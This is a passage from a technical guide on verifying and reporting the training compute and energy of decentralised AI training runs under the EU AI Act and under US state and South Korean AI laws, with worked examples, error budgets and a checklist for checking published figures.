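The long-term rating is needed because a contributor's score can vary widely from one round to the next, though rankings within a round are steadier. In a simulation with three contributors, the one that trained on 800,000 tokens per round clearly outscored the one that trained on 400,000, and a contributor whose copy of the model was three rounds behind soon fell in the ratings.

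Neither paper on Gauntlet reports how often it rejects good updates or accepts bad ones, though Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that some harmful updates can get through. The papers also don't report how much compute validation uses, but it should be small compared with training, because validators test a few contributors on a little text. Contributors need no special hardware, but a validator needs enough memory for the whole model, about 145 gigabytes for Covenant-72B at 16 bits per parameter.

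Scoring updates is a poor way to count operations. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, contributors could process as much text as they liked, so the team could only estimate the total at 100 to 200 billion tokens. This puts the training compute between about 7 × 10^20 and 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP. Covenant-72B's total is easier to estimate because it had a standard batch size and a fixed training period. A coordinator who wants to use accepted updates as evidence of compute should set both in the same way, or have the software log the tokens behind each update.

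### Repeating the work

A stricter check is to have two contributors do the same job and compare the results. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the company Gensyn that settles disagreements without a third full run. During training, both contributors save copies of the model at intervals and compute a short fingerprint of each copy. If their final results differ, a referee compares the fingerprints and finds the first interval in which they diverge. The contributors repeat that interval with more frequent fingerprints, and keep narrowing it down until they reach a single training step. They then compare fingerprints for each operation within that step. The referee recalculates only the first operation on which they disagree, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

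If contributors save 20 copies of the model at each stage, they redo less than 6% of the training during a dispute. Saving 100 copies reduces this to about 1%, but the copies take up several terabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters.

Honest contributors can also get different results from the same calculation, because chips round the result of each addition and different chips add numbers in different orders. Gensyn's software forces every chip to use the same order, which slows training. On an A100, training a 1-billion-parameter model took 67% longer, so two runs take about 3.3 times as much computing time as one ordinary run. On the older T4, they take about 9.5 times as much. A cryptographic proof of the calculation would take far more, which Arun and colleagues estimate at no less than 10,000 times as much as the calculation itself.

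Verde guarantees the right result if at least one contributor is honest but can accept a wrong result if none is, so it has no error rate in the usual sense. The published version works only with 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU per contributor. It could not have checked Covenant-72B, whose participants each needed at least eight GPUs.

A coordinator can save most of the cost by repeating only a random sample of batches. Suppose a contributor fakes 10% of its batches and the coordinator repeats 30 of them. If a repeat always exposes a fake, the chance of finding at least one is:

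1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%

The chance of catching a contributor who fakes only 1% falls to 26%, but an error of 1% hardly affects the total. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) objects that random sampling can miss attacks that damage a model within a few steps. This is a serious problem for the model's quality, but it matters less for the compute record, which the coordinator can still correct weeks later.

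Checking a sample of training steps slows training even when the checks run alongside it. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) tests a system in which a secure processor checks some of the steps an ordinary, older GPU performs during privacy-protecting training. Checking 15% of the steps added 30.2% to the training time of RoBERTa-large, a fairly small language model, partly because training had to wait for the checks to finish. More checking machines would shorten the wait.

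### Fingerprints of generated text

In reinforcement learning, contributors often generate text while the coordinator's machines update the parameters. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes Prime Intellect's method for checking that a contributor generated the text with the right model.

Just before a model chooses a token, it computes a long list of intermediate values. Every 32 tokens, the contributor's software packs the 128 largest values into a 258-byte fingerprint. A validator later runs the same model over the finished text, recomputes the values and compares them with the fingerprint. Checking can be up to 100 times faster than generation because the validator can process the whole text at once, whereas the contributor had to generate it one token at a time.

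The method uses the largest values because rounding differences between chips affect them least. The validator rejects a fingerprint if more than 38 of the 128 values differ in approximate size, or if the finer differences are too large. When Ong and colleagues used the correct model and instructions on various combinations of A100s, RTX 4090s and software settings, at most 28 values differed. When they secretly changed the instructions given to the model, at least 67 differed. Their tests produced no false alarms and missed no changes, but the method has known weaknesses, particularly in detecting subtle changes to a model.

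Prime Intellect used TOPLOC in the INTELLECT-2 run. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) reports that making the fingerprints slowed generation by about 1%, and that validators usually finished their checks within a minute. Validators tested random samples of the answers, and contributors did not know in advance which ones. A contributor whose work failed lost a deposit and its place in the run. Because long answers take more compute to generate, contributors had a reason to cut them short, so validators checked that each answer had ended properly. The software assigned the practice problems by a fixed formula to stop contributors from picking easy ones.

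Contributors can use consumer graphics cards, but a validator needs enough memory to run the full model. TOPLOC is useful for the compute record when the provider has to count generated tokens, as it may have to for private synthetic data. It doesn't check the updates that contributors send during pretraining, so it would not have helped with Covenant-72B.

### Signed reports from secure chips

Some recent data-centre chips can produce a signed report about themselves, a process called attestation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware measures the software loaded at launch and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with reference values, which Intel says Nvidia keeps in its online service. According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, the results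 include the driver and firmware versions and whether the measurements match.

Such a report is good evidence that a contributor has a genuine chip of the claimed kind. A coordinator could request one when a machine joins and again at random times, which would make it harder for a rental company to swap the chip partway through. If the secure environment also contains the training software, the report can confirm that the software was unmodified when it started, which makes the working times it sends more trustworthy. The signed report describes the state of the machine, but not how long it trained or how much electricity it used. Proposals to build metering into chips would go further.

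The hardware requirements rule out most volunteers. For full protection, NVIDIA requires a supported GPU and a secure virtual machine on the host, which relies on technology that Intel and AMD build into server processors. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found H100s available with this protection only on Microsoft's and Google's clouds.

The slowdown depends on how much data the chip has to move. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) summarises earlier tests on H100-generation chips, in which text generation ran at close to normal speed when calculation took up most of the time, but transfers were slower. Those tests measured models in use, and training across several chips may slow down more. The signature either passes or fails, so there are no useful error rates to quote. On some machines with several chips, the report leaves out part of the software that manages the connections between them.

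### From verified work to the figures on the form

The AI Act does not require any of these checks, only the figures themselves. The table shows how far each method can confirm the entries on the Code of Practice's form:

| Check | Compute | Chip type | Hours | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update scoring | Shows useful training, but not the amount | No | No | No |
| Repeated work | Yes, for the batches repeated | No | No | No |
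| TOPLOC | Yes, for generated text | No | No | No |
| Signed chip report | No | Yes | Only that the chip was there when it signed | No |

TOPLOC tolerates differences between chips by design, so it cannot distinguish an A100 from an RTX 4090. Update scoring has the same limitation. Eight B200s could have done a Covenant-72B participant's standard work at 24% of their peak speed and, based on speed alone, eight H200s could have done it at 54% of theirs. Either set of chips could have produced a valid update, but the B200s are rated at about 8 kilowatts in total and the H200s at 5.6.

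These methods therefore support the architecture-based estimate much more than the energy figure. Validators also use electricity, so they belong in the coordinator's log of its own machines.

Regulators have a similar problem. Erben and colleagues write that an authority without access to the hardware can only check a provider's figures against other information, and that this cannot reliably expose fraud. Such checks can still catch many ordinary mistakes, and a small project can do them with a spreadsheet.

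### Plausibility checks for a small project

The contributor logs already contain what most of these checks need:

- **Speed.** Compare each machine's tokens per second with a short test on the same type of chip. For a dense model, the absolute limit is the chip's peak speed divided by six times the number of parameters.
- **Power.** Look for chips that seem to train at idle power, or that draw far more than their rated maximum.
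- **Bills.** The chip-hours on an invoice should be slightly higher than those in the log, because cloud firms charge for set-up time and often round up. If the log shows more hours than the bill, something is wrong. The bill gives only an upper limit, since the customer may have used the machine for other work as well.
- **Outliers.** Compare machines that have the same chip and hold the same part of the model.

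To find outliers, the coordinator can use a rule from SENTINEL, which Pluralis Research developed to detect corrupted signals passing between parts of a model. The rule flags any value whose distance from the median is at least 1.5 times the gap between the lower and upper quartiles (the values that mark off the bottom and top quarters of the group). Dolatabadi and colleagues adjust the 1.5 during training to keep false alarms below a chosen rate, such as 1%. They tested the system with up to 176 machines and report F1 scores above 90%. An F1 score falls when a system misses bad machines or wrongly flags good ones. Those results don't carry over to speed or power readings, but the rule is easy to apply to them if the group is reasonably large and most of its reports are correct.

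### A worked example

Suppose a project is training a model with 1 billion parameters, and 20 contributors each report a single RTX 5090. Their median speed is 11,000 tokens per second, with quartiles of 10,700 and 11,300. The gap between the quartiles is 600, so the rule flags any machine at least 900 tokens per second faster or slower than the median. For chip power, the median is 385 watts and the quartiles are 375 and 395, so it flags differences of 30 watts or more.

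Four of the machines trained for 13.5 hours and sent these averages:

| Machine | Tokens per second | Chip power | Flagged for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11,000 | 384 W | Nothing |
| B | 8,600 | 360 W | Speed |
| C | 22,000 | 386 W | Speed |
| D | 11,100 | 60 W | Power |

Machine A performs 6 × 10^9 × 11,000 = 6.6 × 10^13 FLOP per second. This is a normal utilisation, at 31% of the RTX 5090's peak of 210 TFLOP per second.

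Machine B runs at 78% of Machine A's speed. The RTX 4090's peak speed is 79% of the RTX 5090's, so the coordinator suspects that Machine B has an RTX 4090 that the contributor reported as an RTX 5090. The log lists 24 gigabytes of memory, which matches an RTX 4090, whereas an RTX 5090 has 32. If the log had listed 32, overheating would have been a more likely explanation for the lower speed.

Machine C would need a utilisation of 63%, just above the usual range for language models and twice that of its neighbours. The coordinator asks for the rental invoice, which lists two RTX 5090s for 14 hours. The hours match the log after rounding up. The contributor's software had counted the tokens from both cards but recorded the power of only one.

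Machine D could not have trained at normal speed on 60 watts, so its sensor or driver is probably at fault. The coordinator treats the reading as missing and uses the group's median of 385 watts instead.

The corrections raise the combined chip energy of the four machines from 16 to 26 kilowatt-hours, assuming that Machine C's second card drew as much as its first. They also move 13.5 hours from one chip type to another and add 13.5 hours for the missing card. They don't change the token count of about 2.6 billion or the architecture-based estimate of 1.5 × 10^19 FLOP. A validator could have accepted every update from these machines without noticing any of the three errors.

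All three have innocent explanations, so a coordinator should ask contributors about odd readings before removing them or withholding payment. SENTINEL also allows for temporary faults. It bans a machine immediately for an extreme deviation and otherwise after five violations, and it takes one violation off the count after 100 consecutive clean steps. The coordinator should keep the original report next to any corrected one, with the date and reason for the change, so that later readers can see how the total was reached.

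## Reconciling the estimates and reporting a figure

Once the coordinator has corrected the contributors' logs, it can compare the architecture-based estimate of training compute with the hardware-based one. The two never match exactly, so the provider has to choose one to report, work out how wrong it could be, and explain why the two estimates differ.

### From the logs to two estimates

Suppose a company coordinates the training of a dense 40-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens. Over 70 days, 80 contributors connect rented servers with H100s or A100s. The company will sell access to the model only through its own website, so it cannot use the open-source exemption.

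The architecture-based estimate takes one line:

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

This is nearly five times the threshold for a general-purpose model and about 5% of the threshold for systemic risk.

The logs cover all the time that machines were connected, including exchanges of updates:

| | H100 | A100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 300,000 | 200,000 | 500,000 |
| Peak speed (TFLOP per second) | 989 | 312 | |
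| Total at peak speed | 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.29 × 10^24 FLOP |

The two methods agree if the chips averaged 37% of their peak speed. That is a normal utilisation for training a language model, so neither estimate looks badly wrong. But this is a weak test, because with these chip-hours any total between 2.6 × 10^23 and 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP would imply a utilisation in the normal range of 20% to 60%.

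The company makes a second estimate, which does not depend on the total token count, by timing several complete rounds, including exchanges, on each type of chip. If the H100s reach 36% and the A100s 40%, the logged hours give 4.7 × 10^23 FLOP, 1% below the first estimate. The close match is partly luck, because the logs are incomplete.

### Filling in for missing logs

Eight of the 80 contributors never sent usable logs, so the chip-hours and the energy total are both too low. The architecture-based estimate is not affected, because the company counted the tokens itself.

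The company can estimate the missing hours more accurately from the training record than from the number of missing contributors, because contributors differ greatly in size. Suppose the record shows that the eight missing contributors, a tenth of the total, processed 6% of the tokens. The logged hours then cover 94% of the work, and dividing them by 0.94 gives about 532,000 chip-hours, of which 319,000 are on H100s and 213,000 on A100s.

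That calculation assumes that the missing contributors had the same mix of chips as everyone else. At the speeds the company measured, their tokens would have taken about 22,000 hours on H100s alone or 64,000 on A100s alone, rather than the 32,000 it added. The FLOP count hardly changes, because the chips processed the same text either way. But the hardware days could be noticeably wrong, so the company should at least ask the eight missing contributors which chips they used.

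Including the missing hours raises the hardware-based estimate to 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP, 5% more than the architecture-based one. Some of that 5% is probably computation that did not contribute to the model, such as rejected updates and steps lost in restarts. The guidelines use a narrower total for a model of this size, which excludes such computation, so the company reports 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP and keeps the higher figure as a check.

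### What the 30% margin allows

The European Commission defines its 30% margin as a share "of the reported estimate" (paragraph 123 of its guidelines), so the true value must lie between 0.7 and 1.3 times that estimate.

An acceptable report can overstate the true value by up to about 43% (the true value divided by 0.7) but understate it by only about 23% (the true value divided by 1.3). If the example project used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, it could report anything from 3.7 × 10^23 to 6.9 × 10^23.

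Suppose the company had not timed its chips and had instead used the 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes in its own examples. The logged hours would give 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 35% above the true value of 4.8 × 10^23. The true value would still be within the margin, because 70% of the reported figure is 4.5 × 10^23. But the incomplete logs offset part of the error in the assumed utilisation. Adding the missing hours raises the estimate to 6.9 × 10^23 and the lower limit to just over 4.8 × 10^23, so the report narrowly fails.

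A provider cannot test its report this way, because nobody knows the true value. The Commission therefore relies on the provider's best judgement and expects it to document its assumptions, method and uncertainties. A company that has measured 36% on its H100s would struggle to defend 50% as its best judgement, even if the result fell within the margin.

### An error budget

An error budget lists each way in which the estimate could be wrong and how much difference it could make. For the example project, it might look like this:

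| Source of error | Possible difference between the true value and 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|
| Token counters that disagree | −1% to +1% |
| Accepted updates based on less text than recorded | −3% to 0 |
| Parameter count rounded to 40 billion | −1% to +1% |
| Attention, which the simple formula omits | 0 to +5% |
| All errors in the same direction | −5% to +7% |

The true value should therefore lie between about 4.6 × 10^23 and 5.1 × 10^23 FLOP, well within the margin's range of 3.4 × 10^23 to 6.2 × 10^23. The attention entry assumes 64 layers, a width of 7,168 and sequences of 4,096 tokens.

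Comparing the two methods would not have revealed the missing attention operations, because the company calculated its chips' utilisation with the same 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Both estimates are therefore about 5% too low. Agreement between them is good evidence about hours, chips and token counts, but not about an assumption they share.

The energy figure is much less certain. Suppose the logs show that the chips used 218 MWh. Dividing by 0.94 to account for the missing contributors gives 232 MWh, and multiplying by typical overheads of 1.5 for the servers and 1.3 for the buildings gives a total of about 450 MWh. Using the low and high ends of both overheads, with a 5% error in the chip sensors, gives a range of about 320 to 700 MWh. The missing logs add little uncertainty, since the chips they cover would have used roughly 12 MWh if they were all H100s and 19 MWh if they were all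 A100s. To narrow the range, the company needs better information about the servers and buildings.

The guidelines set no error margin for energy, so a wide range is not in itself a breach.

### The entries on the form

In the Code of Practice's *Model Documentation Form*, some entries for the AI Office are more precise than those for national authorities:

| Entry | For the AI Office | For national authorities |
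|---|---|---|
| Training time | 70 days; 1 × 10^4 H100 days and 9 × 10^3 A100 days | 1–3 months |
| Training compute | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP |
| Training energy | 450 MWh | 450 MWh |

There is no separate space for the range, so it has to go in the description of the method. The form recommends about 100 words for the energy method. The company could write:

> We estimate training compute at 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP (6 × 40 billion parameters × 2.0 trillion tokens), with an estimated error of −5% to +7%. We counted tokens from accepted updates and excluded attention and rejected updates. As a check, we calculated compute from chip-hours and measured utilisation, which gave 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP, including rejected updates. We estimate energy use at about 450 MWh, with a likely range of 320–700 MWh. Chip sensors recorded 218 MWh, which we divided by 0.94 because contributors without logs processed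 6% of tokens. We then multiplied by 1.5 for the rest of each server and by 1.3 for cooling and other building overheads. Both multipliers are assumptions.

The company should keep the spreadsheet behind these entries, with a date and version number, in case the AI Office asks how it reached them.

### How far the methods can differ

The two estimates for a published model rarely agree as closely as they do in this invented example. In their study for the Commission's research centre, Erben and colleagues compared hardware-based and architecture-based estimates for 23 models and found that they differed by an average factor of 1.4 ± 0.68. They also cite earlier work in which the methods differed by at most a factor of two, even when the researchers had to guess some of the inputs.

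Even when two estimates differ by only a factor of 1.4, the choice of which to report can determine whether a provider meets the Commission's margin. Reporting the higher estimate keeps the provider just inside the margin if the lower one is true, but reporting the lower estimate puts it outside if the higher one is true.

One of the Commission's own examples, "Model H", seems to show a much larger gap. The Commission converted this 1-billion-parameter language model's 370,000 H100-hours to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, the highest figure among its eight examples. Meta's model card for Llama 3.2 1B lists the same number of hours on the same type of chip, for a model with 1.23 billion parameters. The Commission does not name Model H, but these matches strongly suggest that it is Llama 3.2 1B.

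The card also says that Meta pretrained the model on up to 9 trillion tokens, which allows the other calculation:

6 × (1.23 × 10^9) × (9 × 10^12) = 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP

The result is about a tenth of the Commission's figure and implies that the chips averaged 5% of their peak speed. It would move Model H from the highest of the eight examples to the lowest, below the threshold that Model H helped to justify. Because 9 trillion is an upper limit, the real gap could be wider.

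Several features of the training could explain the low utilisation:

- **Distillation.** During pretraining, the model learned from the outputs of two larger Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Meta lists 86,000 GPU-hours separately for generating those outputs. Running both teachers over all 9 trillion tokens would take about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than four times what the chips could do in 86,000 hours at their 16-bit peak. Either the teachers processed only part of the text, or some of their work took place during the hours listed as training.
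- **Pruning.** Meta made the model by cutting down a larger one. If the 370,000 hours include any training before the cut, the chips were working on more than 1.23 billion parameters at the time.
- **Later training.** The token count covers only pretraining, but Meta then put its chat models through several rounds of fine-tuning and preference training, and the hours may include some of that.
- **Inefficiency.** A small model gives each chip little arithmetic to do between transfers of data, and loading the teachers' outputs adds to the traffic.

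Long texts cannot explain the whole gap. The model has 16 layers and a width of 2,048, so even if every training text had filled the model's context window of about 131,000 tokens, attention would have raised the total only to about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

For compute that directly updated the model's parameters, the lower figure is probably more accurate, because the higher one depends on the Commission's assumed utilisation. Neither figure includes the compute used to train the larger model that Meta cut down, although paragraph 121 of the guidelines suggests that this compute should count towards the cumulative total. Meta's energy data would not settle which figure is right, because Meta calculated it from the same GPU-hours at 700 watts per chip. The 10^23 threshold does not depend on Model H, as the Commission's estimates for the other seven models range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

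Erben and colleagues suggest that providers estimate compute both ways and use the harmonic mean, a type of average that is closer to the smaller number. This does no harm for the example project, where it gives 4.9 × 10^23 FLOP. For Model H it gives 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and both original estimates differ from that by more than 30%. Averaging is useful when the estimates nearly agree, but when they are far apart, the provider needs to find out why and report the figure that fits the legal definition.

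They generally prefer the hardware-based method for regulation because it is simple and reveals less about how a developer trains its models. This suits a company with one large cluster of identical chips. A decentralised project usually has better evidence of how many tokens it processed than of how many hours its contributors' hardware ran, so it should normally report the architecture-based figure.

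Erben and colleagues also propose treating a difference of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. Model H's difference is just under tenfold, and its developer may have done nothing wrong. A tenfold limit would also miss most of the errors that matter to a small project, such as using a sparse peak speed, which doubles the estimate.

### When the total is close to a threshold

Suppose the same company plans a larger model, with 200 billion parameters and 7 trillion tokens. The simple formula gives 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, apparently well below the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. But cumulative training compute includes more:

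| Work | Compute |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Rejected updates, at 15% of accepted work | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 1 trillion tokens of private synthetic text from a model of the same size | 4 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Total | 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP |

On a cautious reading, the guidelines include rejected updates, which puts the plan slightly above the threshold. The company should notify the Commission within two weeks of making the estimate and before training starts.

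A token count is a more useful warning level for daily monitoring. In this plan, each trillion tokens adds 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 1.38 × 10^24 with rejected updates, so the run would cross the threshold at about 6.96 trillion tokens. If the company rejects only 10% of the work, it can train on almost 7.3 trillion tokens before crossing, so the planned 7 trillion would stay below the threshold. The company can only estimate the rejection rate before the run, so it should recalculate every week or so. If the rate rises and the new forecast passes 10^25 FLOP, the two-week period starts then.

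The Commission expects a provider to notify it when the provider can reasonably foresee that its model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold, but does not define that likelihood as a percentage. With an error of up to the full 30%, the true total may exceed 10^25 FLOP if the estimate is above 7.7 × 10^24. A coordinator in that range should reduce the uncertainty before training, for example by adding the attention correction, and contact the AI Office if the top of the range is still above the threshold. Such contact is not unusual, as the Commission describes holding "technical compliance dialogues" with providers of the most advanced models since 2025.

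Under paragraph 32, the notification itself needs two main things:

- the estimated compute in FLOP, to two significant figures;
- a description of how the provider estimated it, including any approximations it made where precise information was missing.

To two significant figures, the larger model's total is 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. This does not show whether the total is above or below the threshold, so the description should include the calculation. Erben and colleagues recommend adding the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation, the training time and the basic design of the model, so that the Commission can check the estimate. For an open network, the company could give minimum and maximum scenarios for the number of machines.

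A provider can send arguments that its model poses no systemic risk along with its notification. The Commission strongly advises including actual or forecast benchmark results and details of anything that may affect the model's capabilities, such as its size, training data, methods and context length.

Erben and colleagues think that developers usually know one to three weeks before the main pretraining run that a model will cross the threshold. They propose that developers send an initial notice once they have settled their compute allocation, then add more detail after training and again when the model is final. The Act requires only the first notification, but later updates would suit decentralised runs, whose hardware may change a lot during training.

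A provider gains nothing by delaying notification, because the extra obligations apply from the moment the model meets the condition for systemic risk. If the provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative and impose a fine. Mätzler reports that the AI Office's first information requests asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about those obligations.

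The provider of a model near 10^23 FLOP does not need to submit a notification but still has to know whether the documentation duty applies. The European Commission's guidelines compare the narrower "training compute" with this threshold, while its online FAQ refers to 10^23 operations of "cumulative compute". The network in the earlier example, which generates private synthetic text for fine-tuning, would be below the threshold under the guidelines and above it under the FAQ. If a project's two totals fall on opposite sides of the threshold, the provider should keep the documentation or ask the AI Office which total applies.

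### Checking another project's figure

A journalist, funder or company that wants to build on a model can check most published figures with a calculator. The limits below are rules of thumb, not legal tests.

1. Establish what the figure covers: pretraining alone, all training compute, or the cumulative total with private synthetic data.
2. Recalculate it as 6 × active parameters × tokens processed, including repeats.
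3. Divide the reported compute by what the chips could have done in their logged hours at their ordinary (not sparse) peak speed. The result is the implied utilisation. Below 20% or above 60%, ask what else the hours include or which hours are missing.
4. Ask how the project measured utilisation. If it used the total token count, its two estimates are really one.
5. Compare the two estimates. A difference of up to about 30% is ordinary. Ask for an explanation of anything larger, and for the logs if one is more than twice the other.
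6. Ask how many contributors sent no logs, what share of the tokens they processed, and how the project filled the gap.
7. Divide the FLOP by the megawatt-hours. At 37% utilisation and with typical overheads, expect about 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP per MWh for H100s and 7 × 10^20 for A100s. The example project, which used both, has 1.1 × 10^21. A result about twice as high as expected often means that the energy figure covers only the chips.
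8. Look for a range around the energy figure. Two significant figures with no range and no stated method are probably a guess.
9. Compare the model's benchmark results with those of models of similar age and compute. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that do unusually well for their reported compute. The cause may be an undercount, but it may also be better data or a strong teacher model.
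10. If the figure is just below a threshold, recalculate it with the top of the error range and any doubtful items included.
11. Ask for the dated calculation and the name of the person who keeps it. If the project published a fingerprint of its log, check that the archived file still matches.

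## Rules outside the AI Act, and duties on hardware owners

Developers also need to estimate a project's compute to know whether laws outside the EU apply to it. California, New York and South Korea all use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The main duties under these laws concern safety and public disclosure, not compute records.

### What California, New York and South Korea count

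The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original training run and the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. SB 53 does not mention synthetic data, which can count towards the EU's cumulative total. It also lists no exclusions, so a cautious coordinator would include rejected updates and repeated work.

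SB 53 covers anyone who has started training and "intends to use" that much computing power, so a developer needs an estimate before training begins. Before releasing the model, the developer must publish a transparency report giving its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. The report does not have to include compute or energy figures. Developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Only these large developers face the law's civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

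Under California's SB 53, a developer does not "deploy" a model by giving it to someone mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it. Sending the current parameters to contributors during training should therefore not count as a release under that law, whereas the AI Act leaves the question open.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments align the Act with California's SB 53 and take effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same compute test, transparency report and revenue limit as SB 53. Large developers must also file a statement of their ownership and contacts, but it need not include compute. The state's Department of Financial Services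 has broad power to make rules under the Act, so it may require more information later.

New York's definitions fit collaborative projects better than the EU's do. A developer can be a "group of persons acting in concert", which seems to include a collective with no legal form. New York's Act covers models developed even partly in the state, so one contributor's server there might be enough. A coordinator can check whether any server was in New York from the grid regions in its log, because the state has its own grid operator. Accredited universities are exempt when they do academic research on AI models, but only if they are in New York.

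South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Its safety duties apply to systems trained with a cumulative total of at least 10^26 FLOP. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) describes these duties as a risk management plan, measures to protect users, and reporting. ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that systems must also meet other criteria, including one on state-of-the-art technology. A decentralised model that reached 10^26 FLOP but was well behind the best models might therefore fall outside the Act. (ZwillGen gives the threshold in FLOP per *second*, but it is a cumulative total.) Yoo (2026) reports that the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it investigates or fines anyone.

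| | California | New York | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute test | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | At least 10^26 FLOP |
| Later fine-tuning | Counts | Counts | Total is cumulative |
| Other tests | Revenue, for the heavier duties | Revenue, for the heavier duties | Several, including state-of-the-art technology |
| Compute record | Not required | Not required | Not among the main duties |
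| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 22 January 2026 |

Both state laws face federal opposition. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order cannot override a state law, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling, and SB 53 by its own terms does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Hochul still signed the RAISE Act later that month. A developer close to 10^26 FLOP should check for new rulings and federal legislation before relying on either law.

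### How far decentralised runs are from 10^26

The largest well-documented decentralised runs are far below these thresholds. Covenant-72B reached about 0.5% of 10^26 FLOP, or 0.7% counting its rejected updates. INTELLECT-1 reached 0.06% and Pluralis-8B 0.03%. Marin, which is open but not decentralised, reached 2.5%.

At Epoch AI's estimated growth rate of 20-fold a year, a decentralised run would reach 10^26 FLOP around the end of 2027. That date looks optimistic because of the hardware required. At Covenant-72B's speed per chip, a 10^26 FLOP run as long as Covenant-72B's (81 days) would need about 28,000 B200s. Covenant-72B's accepted participants supplied about 135 at a time.

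The amount of training text needed is less of an obstacle. Covenant's successor project has planned a trillion-parameter model. If the model is dense, its training would cross the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens, slightly fewer than Marin has already trained on.

### The American order of 2023

All these laws place duties on the developer, who may have no access to the power meters. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, also placed some on hardware owners. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) says the order required reports on clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second with network links above 100 gigabits per second. Reaching that speed would take about 100,000 H100s at their ordinary 16-bit peak, while INTELLECT-1 used at most 112, spread over several sites.

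The order also called for American cloud firms to verify the identity of foreign customers. The Commerce Department had proposed the detailed rule but not finalised it when policy writer Dean Ball discussed it in 2024 in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Ansari, a computing researcher at the University of Chester, still regards the order as proof that governments can run compute reporting and that cloud firms can supply the information. The evidence for customer checks is thin because the rule was only proposed. Ansari also points out that nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if someone tried to deceive the government, and that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on developers' self-reported figures.

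### What EU data centres report, and why it is not enough

The EU already requires some hardware owners to report their energy use for each site, but not for each model. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* applies to data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, equivalent to about 49 of Nvidia's eight-chip H100 servers. By 15 May each year, operators must send a European database their figures for the previous calendar year, including the energy used by the whole site and how much of it reached the computing equipment.

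Such totals cannot show how much energy one model used. For example, a data centre might use 57,000 MWh in a year, of which 43,800 MWh goes to computing equipment. If a contributor rented three H100 servers there for 70 days, the servers would use about 51 MWh at full power, or 0.1% of the equipment's total, too little to notice. The database does not record which machines each customer used or for how long, so it cannot be used to work out the contributor's share. In a colocation centre, where customers install their own servers, the operator may not know what the machines were doing either. A run from November to February would be split between two annual reports, and machines in homes would not appear in any report.

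The two totals do give the site's PUE, here 57,000 ÷ 43,800, or 1.3. Multiplying the servers' 51 MWh by 1.3 gives about 67 MWh for the contributor, including cooling and other overheads. The regulation requires the Commission and national governments to keep figures for individual sites confidential, but this requirement does not stop an operator from telling a customer its own PUE. A coordinator can therefore ask an EU data centre for its PUE based on its latest annual report, which is better than using a general allowance for overheads.

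### The dispute over secrecy

The public sees only national and EU totals. *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres' energy and water use* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that data centres in Europe used 20.7 terawatt-hours in 2025, about as much electricity as Croatia, though the figure is based on incomplete data. The estimated 560 MWh for Covenant-72B would be about 0.003% of that total.

In late September 2026, the Dutch non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports filed a complaint about this secrecy under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information. The convention's compliance committee was due to decide in November whether to admit the complaint. Investigate Europe's *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* had already reported that the confidentiality clause followed industry lobbying, and that ten legal scholars thought the clause could breach EU transparency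 rules. AFP's *EU denies bowing to tech lobby on data centre green impact* (2026) reported that the Commission denied copying the industry's wording.

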